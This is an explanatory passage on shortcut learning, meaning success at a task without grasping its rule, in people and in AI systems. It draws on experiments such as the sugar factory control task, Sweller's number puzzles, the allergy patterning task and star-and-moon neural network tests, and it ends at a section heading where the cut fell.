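# Completing a task without learning its rule, in people and in machines

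## What it means to complete a task and what it means to have its rule

A person, animal or machine can succeed at a task without learning the rule that makes the successful actions work. Researchers in education call this surface learning, and comparative psychologists call it unintended cue learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped both with failures of artificial neural networks under the name shortcut learning. Learners with and without the rule are hard to tell apart while conditions stay as they were during learning, because both succeed. The difference becomes visible when conditions change and the learner without the rule fails.

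The question has become practical because AI systems now produce correct results, including some in research mathematics, by processes that researchers disagree about. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that trust in such systems requires "the right answer for the right reason". She also grants that this depends on the use, since AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, is useful even though it is a black box. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do.

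### A lamp with three switches

Three on/off switches, A, B and C, control a lamp. The lamp lights when A and B are both on; C does nothing. A player who knows none of this has to light the lamp. The player tries C alone, then A alone, and the lamp stays dark both times. Then the player turns on all three, and the lamp lights.

That is task completion, which means reaching the stated goal by any means. It still leaves many possible rules for the lamp. Three switches have eight possible settings, and a rule assigns "lit" or "dark" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The three tries show the lamp's state for three settings and leave five unknown, so 2⁵ = 32 rules still fit. (If the player also noticed that the lamp was dark with every switch off, 16 remain.) Here are four of the 32, starting with the true one.

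| Switches on | Rule: A and B | Rule: A and C | Rule: B | Rule: A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (tried) | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| A (tried) | dark | dark | dark | dark |
| A, B, C (tried) | lit | lit | lit | lit |
| A, B | lit | dark | lit | dark |
| A, C | dark | lit | dark | dark |
| B | dark | dark | lit | dark |
| B, C | dark | dark | lit | dark |
| none | dark | dark | dark | dark |

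Now switch C jams in the off position. A player who had settled on "A and C" concludes that the lamp is broken and fails, even though switch B is within reach. A player who had settled on "A and B" still lights the lamp, and so does a player who has no view about the rule and turns on every switch that moves.

A task's rule is the relation that determines the outcome in every case of the task, including cases the learner has not met. For the lamp, the rule is the whole "A and B" column, and the winning move was one entry in it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes small game programs with hidden rules, each in sixteen versions that share the rules but differ in layout, starting values and the sequence of actions that wins. Replaying one version's solution on another reaches the goal in at most 5% of cases, while a program that plays from the rules wins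 on all sixteen.

Prior beliefs about what kind of rule to expect quickly narrow the 32 possible rules. Suppose the player assumes that the lamp depends on some group of switches, and needs either all of them or any one of them. Five rules are then left: B; A and B; A and C; B and C; and all three. Psychologists call such a belief an overhypothesis. It helps only while it is true. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents when it fails, by changing the rule of a similar device partway through an experiment.

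A causal rule covers what would happen if something changed, not only what tends to occur together. If a caretaker always flipped B and C together, someone who watched for a year would see the lamp lit exactly when A and C were on. The rule "A and C" would fit everything they saw, but it would be wrong about what happens when C is flipped alone.

Psychologists study how people learn causal rules with the blicket detector, a machine much like the lamp that switches on when the right objects are placed on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults a version with four objects. For some participants the machine needed all of the causal objects together; for others any one of them was enough. The first kind of machine is harder for the same reason the lamp is hard, because one success with two objects does not show whether the first, the second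 or the pair switched the machine on. On that machine, adults who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects 69% of the time and the right type of rule 82% of the time. Other adults only watched, each seeing the same tests and outcomes as one of the active participants, and they scored 45% and 69%. So a learner may not work out the rule even after seeing a record that would allow a careful reader to do so.

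### Shortcuts, and how far a success reaches

A shortcut is a method that works on the cases seen so far but does not follow the underlying rule. For the lamp, "A and C" and "turn everything on" are both shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues built a small demonstration of one by training a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned the locations of the shapes but nothing usable about the shapes themselves. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

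Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases not encountered during learning. It is narrow if the new cases resemble the learned ones and broad if they differ in ways the rule covers. The star-and-moon network generalised narrowly but not broadly. A player who lights a second lamp with the same wiring and three working switches has also generalised narrowly. The jammed switch is only a small test of broad generalisation, because a single changed case can expose one shortcut and miss another. A player who follows the shortcut "turn everything on" still passes it.

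The lamp's wiring determines its rule, but for the stars and moons, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, the "intended" rule depends on who is judging. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape mattered more than location, so the network broke a rule that only the experimenters had in mind. When a machine fails a test like this, part of the fault may lie with examples that never showed what the rule was.

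### Reaching the goal and having the rule

Since either can occur without the other, there are four combinations. A kitchen supplies all of them.

| | Has the rule | Lacks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | A cook who knows that acid curdles hot milk makes fresh cheese with lemon juice, or with vinegar when the lemons run out. | A cook adds lemon juice because the recipe calls for it, and gets the same cheese. |
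| Misses the goal | A cook who knows about the acid answers the phone, and the milk burns. | A cook with no lemons leaves the juice out and ends up with hot milk. |

Some AI agents are like the cook with the recipe. *ICLWorld* (2026) is a benchmark of computer and robot tasks in which the right action depends on a rule. When the rule was withheld, the three models in one comparison succeeded on only a few of the computer runs and none of the robot runs. The few successes were coincidental. In a task about conversations, the screen happened to show unread counts, and a model chose the conversation with the most unread messages, which was what the rule required. In a Minesweeper task, a model took the first safe cell in reading order, which was also the cell the rule required on all three boards. Because the same coincidence produced all three successes, they are little more evidence that the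 model had the rule than one success would be.

An agent can also know a puzzle's rules and still fail to solve it. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests agents on long visual puzzles and periodically checks which rules they can state. In 7 of the 16 sessions where the agent stated every rule correctly at the last questioning, it still left levels unsolved. The rules describe what one move does. To solve the puzzle, an agent must also predict how a whole sequence of moves will affect its later options, and it can know the rules without being able to do this.

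### Three senses of having a rule

When people say a learner has a rule, they may mean that it acts in accord with the rule on new cases, that it can state the rule, or that it contains an internal process that carries the rule out. The puzzle agents had the rules in the sense that they could state them. All three often occur together in a person who has learned something well, which is probably why ordinary speech does not separate them.

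Accord is the simplest of the three. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 with 12, 14, 16 is acting in accord with "add 2". But accord with a rule concerns all cases, and any record of behaviour covers only some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes an extreme version of this problem from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quaddition" that matches addition for every number a person has added so far and gives 5 for all others.

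People can act in accord with a rule without being able to state it. Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge* gives the standard examples of people who speak a language or ride a bicycle but cannot put what they know into words.

Process is the contested sense of having a rule. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined Danish schoolboys learning English, half from one grammar and half from another. The two grammars determine exactly the same correct sentences. In Quine's terms, both fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that there was a case in between, in which native speakers follow a grammar they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker was unconsciously using one grammar and not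 its equivalent. Judgements about which sentences are correct could not show this, because the two grammars agree on every sentence, but a speaker's readiness to accept some transformations of a sentence and not others might.

The lamp example raises the same difficulty. One player works out "A and B" each time, and another has memorised all eight settings of the three switches. Both give the same answers, so no test with those switches can tell them apart by their results. If a fourth switch that does nothing is added, the memoriser has no entry for half the settings. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make this point about arithmetic in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue that a giant table of memorised sums is not competence at addition, because it is no use for a sum outside the table. A network with a general procedure for adding is competent, in their view, even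 if no human adds that way.

An internal process need not contain a written copy of the rule. Drayson cites Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that "knows" to get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents that maxim. The tendency is built into how it processes positions. A correct process also does not ensure correct behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). These networks had formed a general procedure, but memorised answers still interfered with it and lowered their scores on new sums.

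Different senses of having a rule therefore require different kinds of evidence. Changing a task after learning tests whether behavior accords with the rule. Questionnaires and interviews test whether a person can state it. Evidence about the process behind the behavior comes from looking inside the system, or from patterns of error and response that one process would produce and another would not. If a person controls a machine well but fails a questionnaire about it, this suggests that they cannot state the rule, but they may still have it in either of the other senses.

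### Dissociation, performance and competence

Most of the findings in this field take the form of a dissociation, a result in which one ability is present without another, or improves while the other does not. The term comes from neuropsychology. A patient known as D.F. had lost the ability to judge the orientation of a slot, but could put a card through it when asked to do so as if mailing a letter. A single dissociation like this may arise only because one task is harder than the other. If practice makes players quicker at lighting the lamp but no better at explaining it, explaining may just need more practice. A double dissociation is a pair of findings in which each of two abilities changes without the other. If a second form of training had improved the explanations but not the speed, difficulty could not account for both results. Whether a study can support such a claim depends on the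 conditions it compares. Alderete and colleagues report that a fixed plan of reasoning steps and a set of runtime monitors made separate contributions to their agents. The plan improved reasoning about the new rule, and the monitors helped agents notice that the old one no longer applied. But they tested agents with neither, with the plan alone, and with both, and never with the monitors alone, so the design could not show what the monitors do without the plan.

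Performance is the observed score on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to measure. Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. A score can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of nerves. The format of a question can similarly hide a language model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required form, yet may show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. One remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again.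 Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but Firestone notes that they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which takes no control of the hands. Retesting can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

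## People who control a system without learning how it works

In 1982 Sweller, Mawer and Howe gave university students puzzles in which they had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. A computer did the arithmetic. To turn 31 into 3, for example, a student multiplies to get 93, subtracts to get 24, multiplies to get 72 and subtracts to get 3. The same rule, alternating the two moves starting with multiplication, solved every puzzle.

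Most students solved the puzzles easily. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, recalls hardly any failures, and also that "very few students discovered the rule". Aditomo (2009), in *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning*, describes the result in the same way. Neither gives a count. (Sweller's memoir also has 29 in place of 69.)

A student can solve such a puzzle by looking only at the current number and the goal. At 31, the goal of 3 is lower, but subtracting 69 would overshoot it, so the student multiplies by 3 to get 93. Subtracting 69 then gives 24, which is too small to subtract from again, so the student multiplies to get 72. Subtracting 69 once more reaches the goal. By making a sensible choice at each step, the student has alternated between multiplying and subtracting without looking for a pattern.

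Some puzzles would reveal whether a student is using this shortcut. Suppose the task is to turn 80 into 444. Alternating between multiplying and subtracting takes four moves (240, 171, 513, 444). A student who goes by the distance to the goal sees that 240 is still too low, multiplies again to get 720, and then has to subtract four times. Both students reach 444, so an observer would have to look at their moves to tell them apart.

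The psychologists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had identified this as the usual human strategy for solving problems. In means-ends analysis, as they called it, people compare the present state with the goal, find a move that reduces the difference, and repeat. Sweller, Mawer and Howe contrasted it with a "history-cued" process, in which people choose their next move by looking back at their earlier ones. Someone who looks back and sees "multiply, subtract, multiply" may notice the rule. Four of their experiments used problems that people could solve either by finding a rule or by means-ends analysis. The results supported the idea that means-ends analysis tends to reduce transfer to later problems. Two more experiments showed that, besides looking back, people had to see that the new problems were closely related to the old ones.

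If comparing each state with the goal keeps people from noticing the rule, hiding the goal should help. Sweller and Marvin Levine tried this in 1982 with puzzles that included mazes. People who did not know where the finish was could not steer towards it, and they learned more about the maze's layout than people who did know. Sweller reports that removing the goal substantially improved transfer. Sweller and several mathematics and physics teachers then found the same effect with school problems. In geometry, the change can be as small as replacing "find Angle X" with "find the value of as many angles as possible".

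### The sugar factory

The number puzzles each had a definite end. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied tasks in which people have to keep a system under control, and afterwards gave them a written questionnaire about it. In the best known of these tasks, the participant runs a simulated sugar factory. Each month the participant sets the number of workers, sees how much sugar the factory has made, and tries to bring output to a target and keep it there. Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, in hundreds of workers and thousands of tons. The participant does not see the equation that links them:

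new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The noise is randomly −1, 0 or +1. More workers make more sugar. Less intuitively, the minus sign means that high output this month lowers output next month.

Suppose output is 6 and the target is 9. The obvious choice is a workforce of 9, but ignoring the noise, that gives an output of 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, which is too high. If the participant keeps the workforce at 9, perhaps thinking that the factory needs time to settle, output returns to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6. Waiting longer does not help, because while the workforce stays the same, output alternates each month between values equally far above and below the workforce number.

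Solving the equation for the workforce gives the right choice:

workforce = (target + previous output) ÷ 2

The participant should choose the number halfway between the last output and the target. If the last output was 6 and the target is 9, the halfway point is 7.5, so the participant should choose 7 or 8, giving an output of about 8 or 10. Even someone who knew the equation would sometimes miss, because when the halfway point falls between two whole numbers, noise can push the output further from the target. If a month counts as a success whenever output is within 1 of the target, perfect play succeeds in about five months out of six.

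Holt and Osman (2017) note in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* that participants learned to control the system better than chance, although most could not describe how it worked. In Berry and Broadbent's three experiments, practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control.

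That is a double dissociation, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain it, and it is stronger evidence than the number puzzles provide. Berry and Broadbent also found that instruction did improve control when participants had to talk through their decisions as they worked, while talking without instruction had no effect. So the people who had only received instruction had probably learned something useful but failed to apply it.

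Sweller thought it obvious that students told to alternate could have solved any of the number puzzles at once. This is plausible, because "multiply, then subtract" already lists the steps. The factory's equation is less direct. It gives the output for a chosen workforce, so a participant who knows it still has to work backwards every month from the output they want to the workforce they need.

### Exploring without a target

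Participants in the sugar factory task had a target from the beginning. Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) asked what people would learn about a similar system without one. Their participants worked with a simulated tank of sea animals, in which four inputs, such as temperature and salt, affected the numbers of four species. Everyone had time to try different settings. One group knew from the start how many animals of each species they would have to produce (a specific goal). The other group had instructions to explore the tank and find out how it worked (a nonspecific goal), and learned the target only afterwards.

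The researchers then scored participants on structure, by asking them which inputs affected which outputs and how, and on transfer, by having them bring the tank to a new target. The group that had explored did better on both. The two groups did about equally well on the original target, so testing only that target would have shown no difference between them.

The groups also explored differently. In their review of this work, Davis, Bramley and Rehder (*Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, 2020) note that people with narrow goals are less likely to use systematic strategies, the best known of which is to vary one thing at a time. If someone raises only the temperature, they can attribute whatever happens next to the temperature or to changes the tank would have gone through anyway. Someone who changes all four inputs to get closer to a target may succeed without learning which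 change mattered. Schoppek and Fischer (*Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, 2017) report that people who more often vary one thing at a time also understand the system's structure better and control it better.

Burns and Vollmeyer (2002) repeated the comparison with a simpler tank that had three inputs and three outputs, and again found that people with a nonspecific goal did better. In one experiment participants thought aloud, and those with a nonspecific goal spent more of their effort testing hypotheses, although this difference took time to appear. In another, people did better if the researchers gave them a hypothesis to test.

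*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* replicated the effect and extended it to people who learned by watching. A specific goal reduced their accuracy just as it did for people who operated the system. When the instructions did not steer people towards a specific goal, watching was as effective as acting. In the blicket experiment of Samiei and colleagues, by contrast, adults who saw someone else's tests learned less than the adults who had chosen them. The tasks are too different to say why the results differ.

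Exploring a system is not always better than pursuing a specific goal. In *When the goal gets in the way* (2009), participants learned from arrangements of a scale whose outcomes followed a hidden rule. Some saw misleading examples that obscured the rule, and among them only those with a nonspecific goal became fixed on wrong hypotheses. With clearer examples, people who explored without finding the rule did worse on difficult problems than people with a specific goal. The specific-goal group also did better on a final test of difficult problems.

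A person who explores and settles on the wrong rule may therefore do worse than one who has only learned what tends to work. This fits research on the sugar factory and similar tasks, including Berry and Broadbent's 1988 work, in which telling participants to look for the rule often made their control worse. That result is reasonable when the rule is hard to guess, since participants are away from the target during the months they spend testing wrong ideas.

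### Why a goal might get in the way

Sweller's explanation starts from working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. Means-ends analysis fills this store because the solver has to keep in mind the present state, the goal, the difference between them and the moves that might reduce that difference. This may leave no room for noticing what successful solutions have in common, so a person can solve a problem and store nothing about it in long-term memory. Sweller published a computer model in 1988 to support this idea, which he developed into cognitive load theory, now a large body of research on teaching.

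Vollmeyer and Burns explained their results differently, using dual-space theory. In this theory, a learner can search among possible states of the system for one that meets the goal, or among possible rules for one that explains what the system does. On this view, a specific goal leads people to search among the states, so they may have plenty of memory to spare but use it to work out how to reach the goal rather than how the system works.

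Both explanations predict that removing the goal will help people learn, so the basic experiment cannot distinguish between them. They make different predictions for a person who looks for rules while under a heavy mental load. That person should learn little if load prevents learning, but should still learn if the direction of the search is what matters.

Howe's 2013 thesis, *Learning in Complex Tasks* (by a different Howe from the one who studied the number puzzles), tried to create this situation in three experiments. Participants landed planes in a simulated air traffic control task whose rules depended on the weather. The first experiment had 63 participants and encouraged some of them to search for rules while keeping the load equally high for everyone. Those who searched for rules learned more, which favours dual-space theory, but they may also have been more motivated. The second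 had 75 participants and varied load and rule search separately. The two seemed to vary independently between the groups, but overall, people under higher load searched less for rules. In the third, which had 107 participants and better controls, groups encouraged to search for rules did so whatever their load, but other results did not fully fit either theory. Howe tentatively concluded that load does not always determine how much people search for rules, though it may still matter in more complex settings. The thesis was supervised by Burns, who had helped to develop the dual-space account.

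Supporters of cognitive load theory have suggested that the two accounts are compatible, and that load determines how far a person can search for rules. Schoppek and Fischer, however, assume that varying one thing at a time puts a heavy load on working memory, while simple trial and error puts little on it. If they are right, people who explore systematically may learn more than people who chase a target, even though exploring puts more load on working memory. A load theorist can answer that only some kinds of load interfere with learning, since the theory distinguishes the effort of learning from the effort that a badly designed task imposes. But unless the two can be measured separately, the theory can explain any result.

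A specific goal also harmed learning in people who only watched. Watchers do not have to choose moves, so means-ends analysis should burden them less. The finding fits more easily with the idea that the goal changes what people look for.

If solving problems uses up the memory that learning requires, as cognitive load theory holds, students should learn more from studying worked examples, in which someone else has already solved the problem. Aditomo reviewed eleven studies of this and related methods in mathematics and found mixed results. In a 1985 study of algebra by Sweller and Graham Cooper, worked examples helped students generalise to similar problems but not to modified ones. A 1992 study of statistics found that they helped with both.

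People find causal structure hard to learn even when that is their only goal. Davis and colleagues asked adults to work out the causal links in systems of moving sliders, which they could move with a mouse. Participants learned a good deal but made systematic errors. In the model that best explained their answers, participants looked at two sliders at a time instead of weighing the evidence for whole systems. If slider A moves B, and B moves C, someone who looks only at A and C will see C respond to A and may wrongly infer a direct link between them.

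### Remembering what worked

Load and misdirected search may explain why people miss the rule, but they don't explain how people control the sugar factory anyway. In the 1980s, Broadbent and others proposed that people remember specific instances of what worked and do the same when a similar situation comes up.

A player needs to remember very little to do this in the sugar factory. Once output is close to a target of 9, a player who makes good choices will only see outputs from 7 to 11, so five remembered pairs are enough to keep the factory in that range indefinitely.

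| Last month's output | Best workforce for a target of 9 | Best workforce for a target of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 or 9 | 6 or 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 7 or 8 |
| 11 | 10 | 8 |

A new target makes all five pairs wrong. A player who knows the equation can work out the new choices immediately, while one who relies on the pairs has to start again. Changing the target is therefore a transfer test for this task, as jamming a switch was for the lamp.

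Dienes and Fahey (1995) tested the instance explanation directly. People practised on the sugar factory, then said what workforce they would choose in single situations. They did better in situations where they had hit the target during practice than in new ones. Someone using the equation, even unconsciously, should have done about equally well in both.

Computer models show that memory of this kind is enough to produce the behaviour. Holt and Osman describe an instance model, which stores each month as a record of the situation, the choice and the result. In a new situation, it retrieves a similar record in which the choice led to the target, favouring records it has retrieved often. The model needs only two general rules of operation, neither specific to sugar or workers, and its behaviour closely matches that of people. A neural network that learned by association also reproduced the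 results. Other processes could also produce the behaviour. In one comparison, a model that learned to choose among several simple strategies did better under changed conditions than the instance model did.

Taatgen and Wallach, in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*, argue that people can learn both by finding rules and by remembering instances, and that which one succeeds depends on the task. The sugar factory's rule is too hard to work out, so people rely on remembered instances instead. This is convincing for the factory, because its rule includes a minus sign and noise. It does not explain why students missed the simple rule in the number puzzles. Their focus on reaching the goal seems a better explanation there.

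Relying on instance memory becomes a disadvantage when something changes. Holt and Osman point out that it needs immediate feedback and frequent repetition of similar situations, and that it cannot easily explain how people deal with unfamiliar conditions or learn causal structure. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011), a survey of research on knowledge that people cannot consciously access, lists inflexibility as a typical feature of such knowledge. Performance can collapse when experimenters alter the task, but Berry and Broadbent found that skill carried over between control tasks that looked alike, which suggests that what people had learned was partly tied to appearances.

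Schoppek and Fischer divide the knowledge people use in these tasks into three types, which should transfer differently. Instances are records of what the system did after a particular action. Structural knowledge is knowledge of which variables affect which others, and it should help with a new target in the same system but not with a system with a different structure. Strategic knowledge, such as knowing to vary one thing at a time, should help with new systems too.

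They tested this with 165 people, who worked on two kinds of control task in different orders. Practice on the simpler task helped people with the harder one, which ran in real time, but practice on the harder task did not help with the simpler one. The benefit came from changing an input, setting every input back to zero, and waiting, which shows what the system does by itself. The researchers had expected it to come from varying one thing at a time. In one of their systems, a patient's level of a substance depended on a medicine and on the level a moment earlier, much as sugar output depends on the previous month. People who never stop intervening have trouble seeing the part of the change that they did not cause.

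### Whether the questions miss what people know

Berry and Broadbent's results contributed to the claim that people have a separate system for unconscious learning. In an influential objection, Shanks and St John (1994) argued that a test can show that people lack conscious knowledge only if it asks about the information they are actually using and is sensitive enough to detect everything they are aware of. Many experiments failed these requirements. For example, a sugar factory player may consciously remember that a workforce of 8 worked well after an output of 7. If the questionnaire asks how workers and output are related, the player will answer incorrectly, and the researcher may conclude that the player's knowledge is unconscious. Shanks and St John thought the evidence supported a distinction between learning rules and learning instances better than one between conscious and unconscious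 learning. Research on category learning draws a similar distinction between rule learners and exemplar learners.

In some experiments, the people who controlled the system best gave the worst answers about it. Researchers had taken this as evidence of two kinds of learning that work against each other. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 levels of output and 12 of workforce, so a questionnaire might ask about any of 144 combinations. A good player stays near the target and sees only a few of them, while a poor player swings up and down and sees many more. In two experiments, people who controlled the system well saw fewer different combinations, and people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. These relationships held only under certain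 conditions, but where they hold, they can explain the negative correlation without a second learning system. The criticism came in part from Berry, whose earlier work had started the debate.

The explanation does not cover all the original results. It concerns differences between good and poor players, whereas the double dissociation came from giving people practice or instruction. It could partly explain why practice did not improve the answers, since practised players spend more time close to the target. It explains less well why instruction improved the answers without improving control.

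Defenders of implicit learning have replied in two main ways, one of which is to use better tests of what people can put into words. Stanley and colleagues (1989) asked participants to explain to another person how to control the system, which let them mention instances, rules of thumb or anything else useful. Their control still improved before their explanations did. This answers part of the objection, though people may leave out knowledge they doubt is relevant.

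The other reply is to change the definition. Dienes and Berry (1997) accept that people often cannot freely describe how they make their decisions, and say that the knowledge behind those decisions is implicit in the sense that people may not know they have it. Researchers can test for this by asking participants how confident they are. If people choose correctly while believing they are guessing, or are no more confident when right than when wrong, they are unaware of their knowledge in this sense, even if a cleverer question could have drawn it out. Augusto uses a similar definition and gives the example of patients with blindsight, who can correctly "guess" that there is a cross on a screen but do not experience seeing it.

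Shanks and St John could accept this result and still deny that there are two learning systems, because a single system might store memories that people trust only sometimes. The disagreement is partly about what "unconscious" should mean, and more experiments on the sugar factory are unlikely to settle that.

Whether people have learned the factory's rule is a separate question, and the evidence on it is clearer. Someone who keeps output steady by remembering what worked, consciously or not, has not learned the equation. Dienes and Fahey found that people did worse in situations where they had not already succeeded. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, which tests only what people can state.

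## People who learn the same examples but generalise differently

Researchers who studied the sugar factory had to infer whether players were using the equation or remembering what had worked. In other experiments, a single answer can show which method a person is using. Everyone learns the same examples, often to about the same accuracy, and is then tested on new cases where the rule and the remembered examples suggest opposite answers.

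### The allergy task

The best known of these experiments is in *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning* (Shanks and Darby, 1998). The participant plays an allergist who predicts whether a patient, Mr X, will react to a meal. Each trial shows a meal of one or two foods. The participant predicts "reaction" or "no reaction", then sees the correct answer.

The rule is that a pair of foods has the opposite effect to each food alone. In the version used in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization* (Wills, Graham and colleagues, 2011), cheese and garlic each cause a reaction alone but not together, while milk and mushrooms cause a reaction only together. In training, participants see both the single foods and the pair for two sets of each type. For four more pairs, they see only the single foods or only the pair, which makes 18 different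 meals in total.

Both types of set are necessary because, if every pair in training were safe, a participant could get new pairs right by assuming that pairs are always safe. In this design, exactly half of the single foods and half of the pairs cause a reaction, so the number of foods in a meal doesn't predict whether it will cause one.

In the test, participants receive no feedback, and the meals now include the ones the researchers held back.

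| Foods | Seen in training | New at test | Prediction from the opposites rule | Prediction from similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, eggs | Each alone: reaction | Both together | No reaction | Reaction |
| Avocado, peanuts | Each alone: no reaction | Both together | Reaction | No reaction |
| Orange squash, bread | Both together: no reaction | Either alone | Reaction | No reaction |
| Pasta, chocolate | Both together: reaction | Either alone | No reaction | Reaction |

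A rule learner expects banana with eggs to have the opposite effect to banana or eggs alone, whereas a feature learner expects the same effect.

A feature learner can get through the training even though cheese with garlic does not act like cheese or garlic alone. Associative theories, which explain learning as the growth of links between cues and outcomes, explain this by treating a familiar pair as a cue in its own right. The pair's link to "no reaction" grows strong enough to outweigh the links of the two foods in it. A new pair has no learned link of its own, so the learner has to predict its effect from the two foods in it.

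Shanks and Darby found both kinds of learner. People who had mastered the training meals were much more likely to follow the rule, while those who had done less well went by similarity. The difference may therefore just be that the rule learners had learned more.

### The same accuracy, different answers

To deal with this, later researchers trained everyone to the same standard. In Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017), *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, 60 volunteers learned which fruit drinks would make a customer happy or sad. The task had the same structure as the allergy task, and volunteers moved on to the test only after getting at least 32 of 36 trials right (89%), which all of them did. On the new cases, 37 people followed the opposites rule more than half the time and 23 did not. Most were inconsistent, with only eight following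 the rule every time and four always going by similarity.

Accuracy at the end of training predicted who would follow the rule, but it accounted for only 12% of the variation. That figure is probably low partly because accuracy varied little, with everyone scoring between 89% and 100%. Even so, people who learned the same examples almost perfectly generalised differently.

Wills, Graham and colleagues changed how people generalised without changing their final accuracy. In their first experiment, half of the 32 students heard six digits before each meal and had to remember them while making their prediction. They then saw one of the digits and had to report which had come next. These students took longer to learn, averaging 6.9 blocks of training against 4.2, but those who reached the 89% standard finished with about the same accuracy as the others (94% and 93%). The researchers then scored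 answers to the new meals from −1 (always going by similarity) to +1 (always following the rule). Students without the extra task averaged 0.65, and those with it averaged −0.33.

The analysis excluded ten students who never reached the standard, seven of them from the group that had to remember digits. Excluding them should have left that group with its better learners, so it is unlikely to explain the result. A second experiment, with 148 students in Singapore, found a smaller difference in the same direction (0.26 and −0.22). Some of these students had to remember digits only during training and others only during the test. Remembering digits during training changed students' answers, but doing so during the test had no detectable effect.

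Wills and colleagues tentatively suggest that everyone starts by memorising meals, and that people with attention to spare may then notice a rule that shortens the list. Someone who knows the rule can replace the 18 meals with one fact for each of the eight pairs of foods. Using the rule takes little effort, but finding it requires thinking of hypotheses and checking them against later meals.

This supports cognitive load theory but does not count against dual-space theory, because people under higher load also searched less for rules in Howe's air traffic experiments. Using a rule may not always be easy, either. In *Working memory load impairs transfer learning in human adults* (2023), 27 adults did worse on a different kind of transfer test when they had to remember something else during the test itself.

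If load matters, people with more working memory should find the rule more often. Wills, Barrasin and McLaren (2011), in *Working Memory Capacity and Generalization in Predictive Learning*, measured capacity in 42 adults by having them check sums while remembering words. When tested on new pairs, the quarter with the highest capacity followed the rule, while the quarter with the lowest relied on similarity. But the lowest quarter had learned the training meals less well. They predicted a reaction to 71% of the meals that had caused one and 39% of the meals that had not, compared with 92% and 13% in the highest quarter. Shanks and Darby's study has the same weakness, so the experiments with digits are better evidence.

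Following the rule correlates with other traits. Don, Goldwater and colleagues (2015), in *Connecting rule-abstraction and model-based choice across disparate learning tasks*, gave students the allergy task and a game of chance. Each of the game's two opening choices usually led to its own second stage, but 30% of the time it led to the other choice's stage. The player then chose again and might win a coin. After a win at the less likely stage, a player who repeats winning choices will make the same opening choice again. A player who has a model of the game will switch, because the other opening choice leads to that stage more often. Students who followed the opposites rule showed more of this second pattern. *Rule abstraction, model-based choice, and cognitive reflection* (2016) repeated the finding, and also found that performance in both tasks correlated with cognitive reflection, the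 tendency to stop and check a tempting first answer.

Rats and pigeons can learn the patterns too. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015) reports that none of 24 rats trained with sounds and lights generalised by the rule, while 26 of 48 people did in a human version of the same procedure. In the comparison with pigeons, all six birds that reached the test generalised by similarity, while 16 of 25 people followed the rule.

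The pigeons also seem to have found a shortcut. In their first problem, they had to peck on one side for single Chinese characters and on the other for pairs. The second problem used new characters and swapped the sides. All seven birds then in the experiment began it with scores below 50%, as they would if they had learned to go by the amount on the screen. The people all learned it within one block. The opposites rule is hard even for people, so the researchers allow that these animals might manage a simpler one.

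### Beyond the range of the examples

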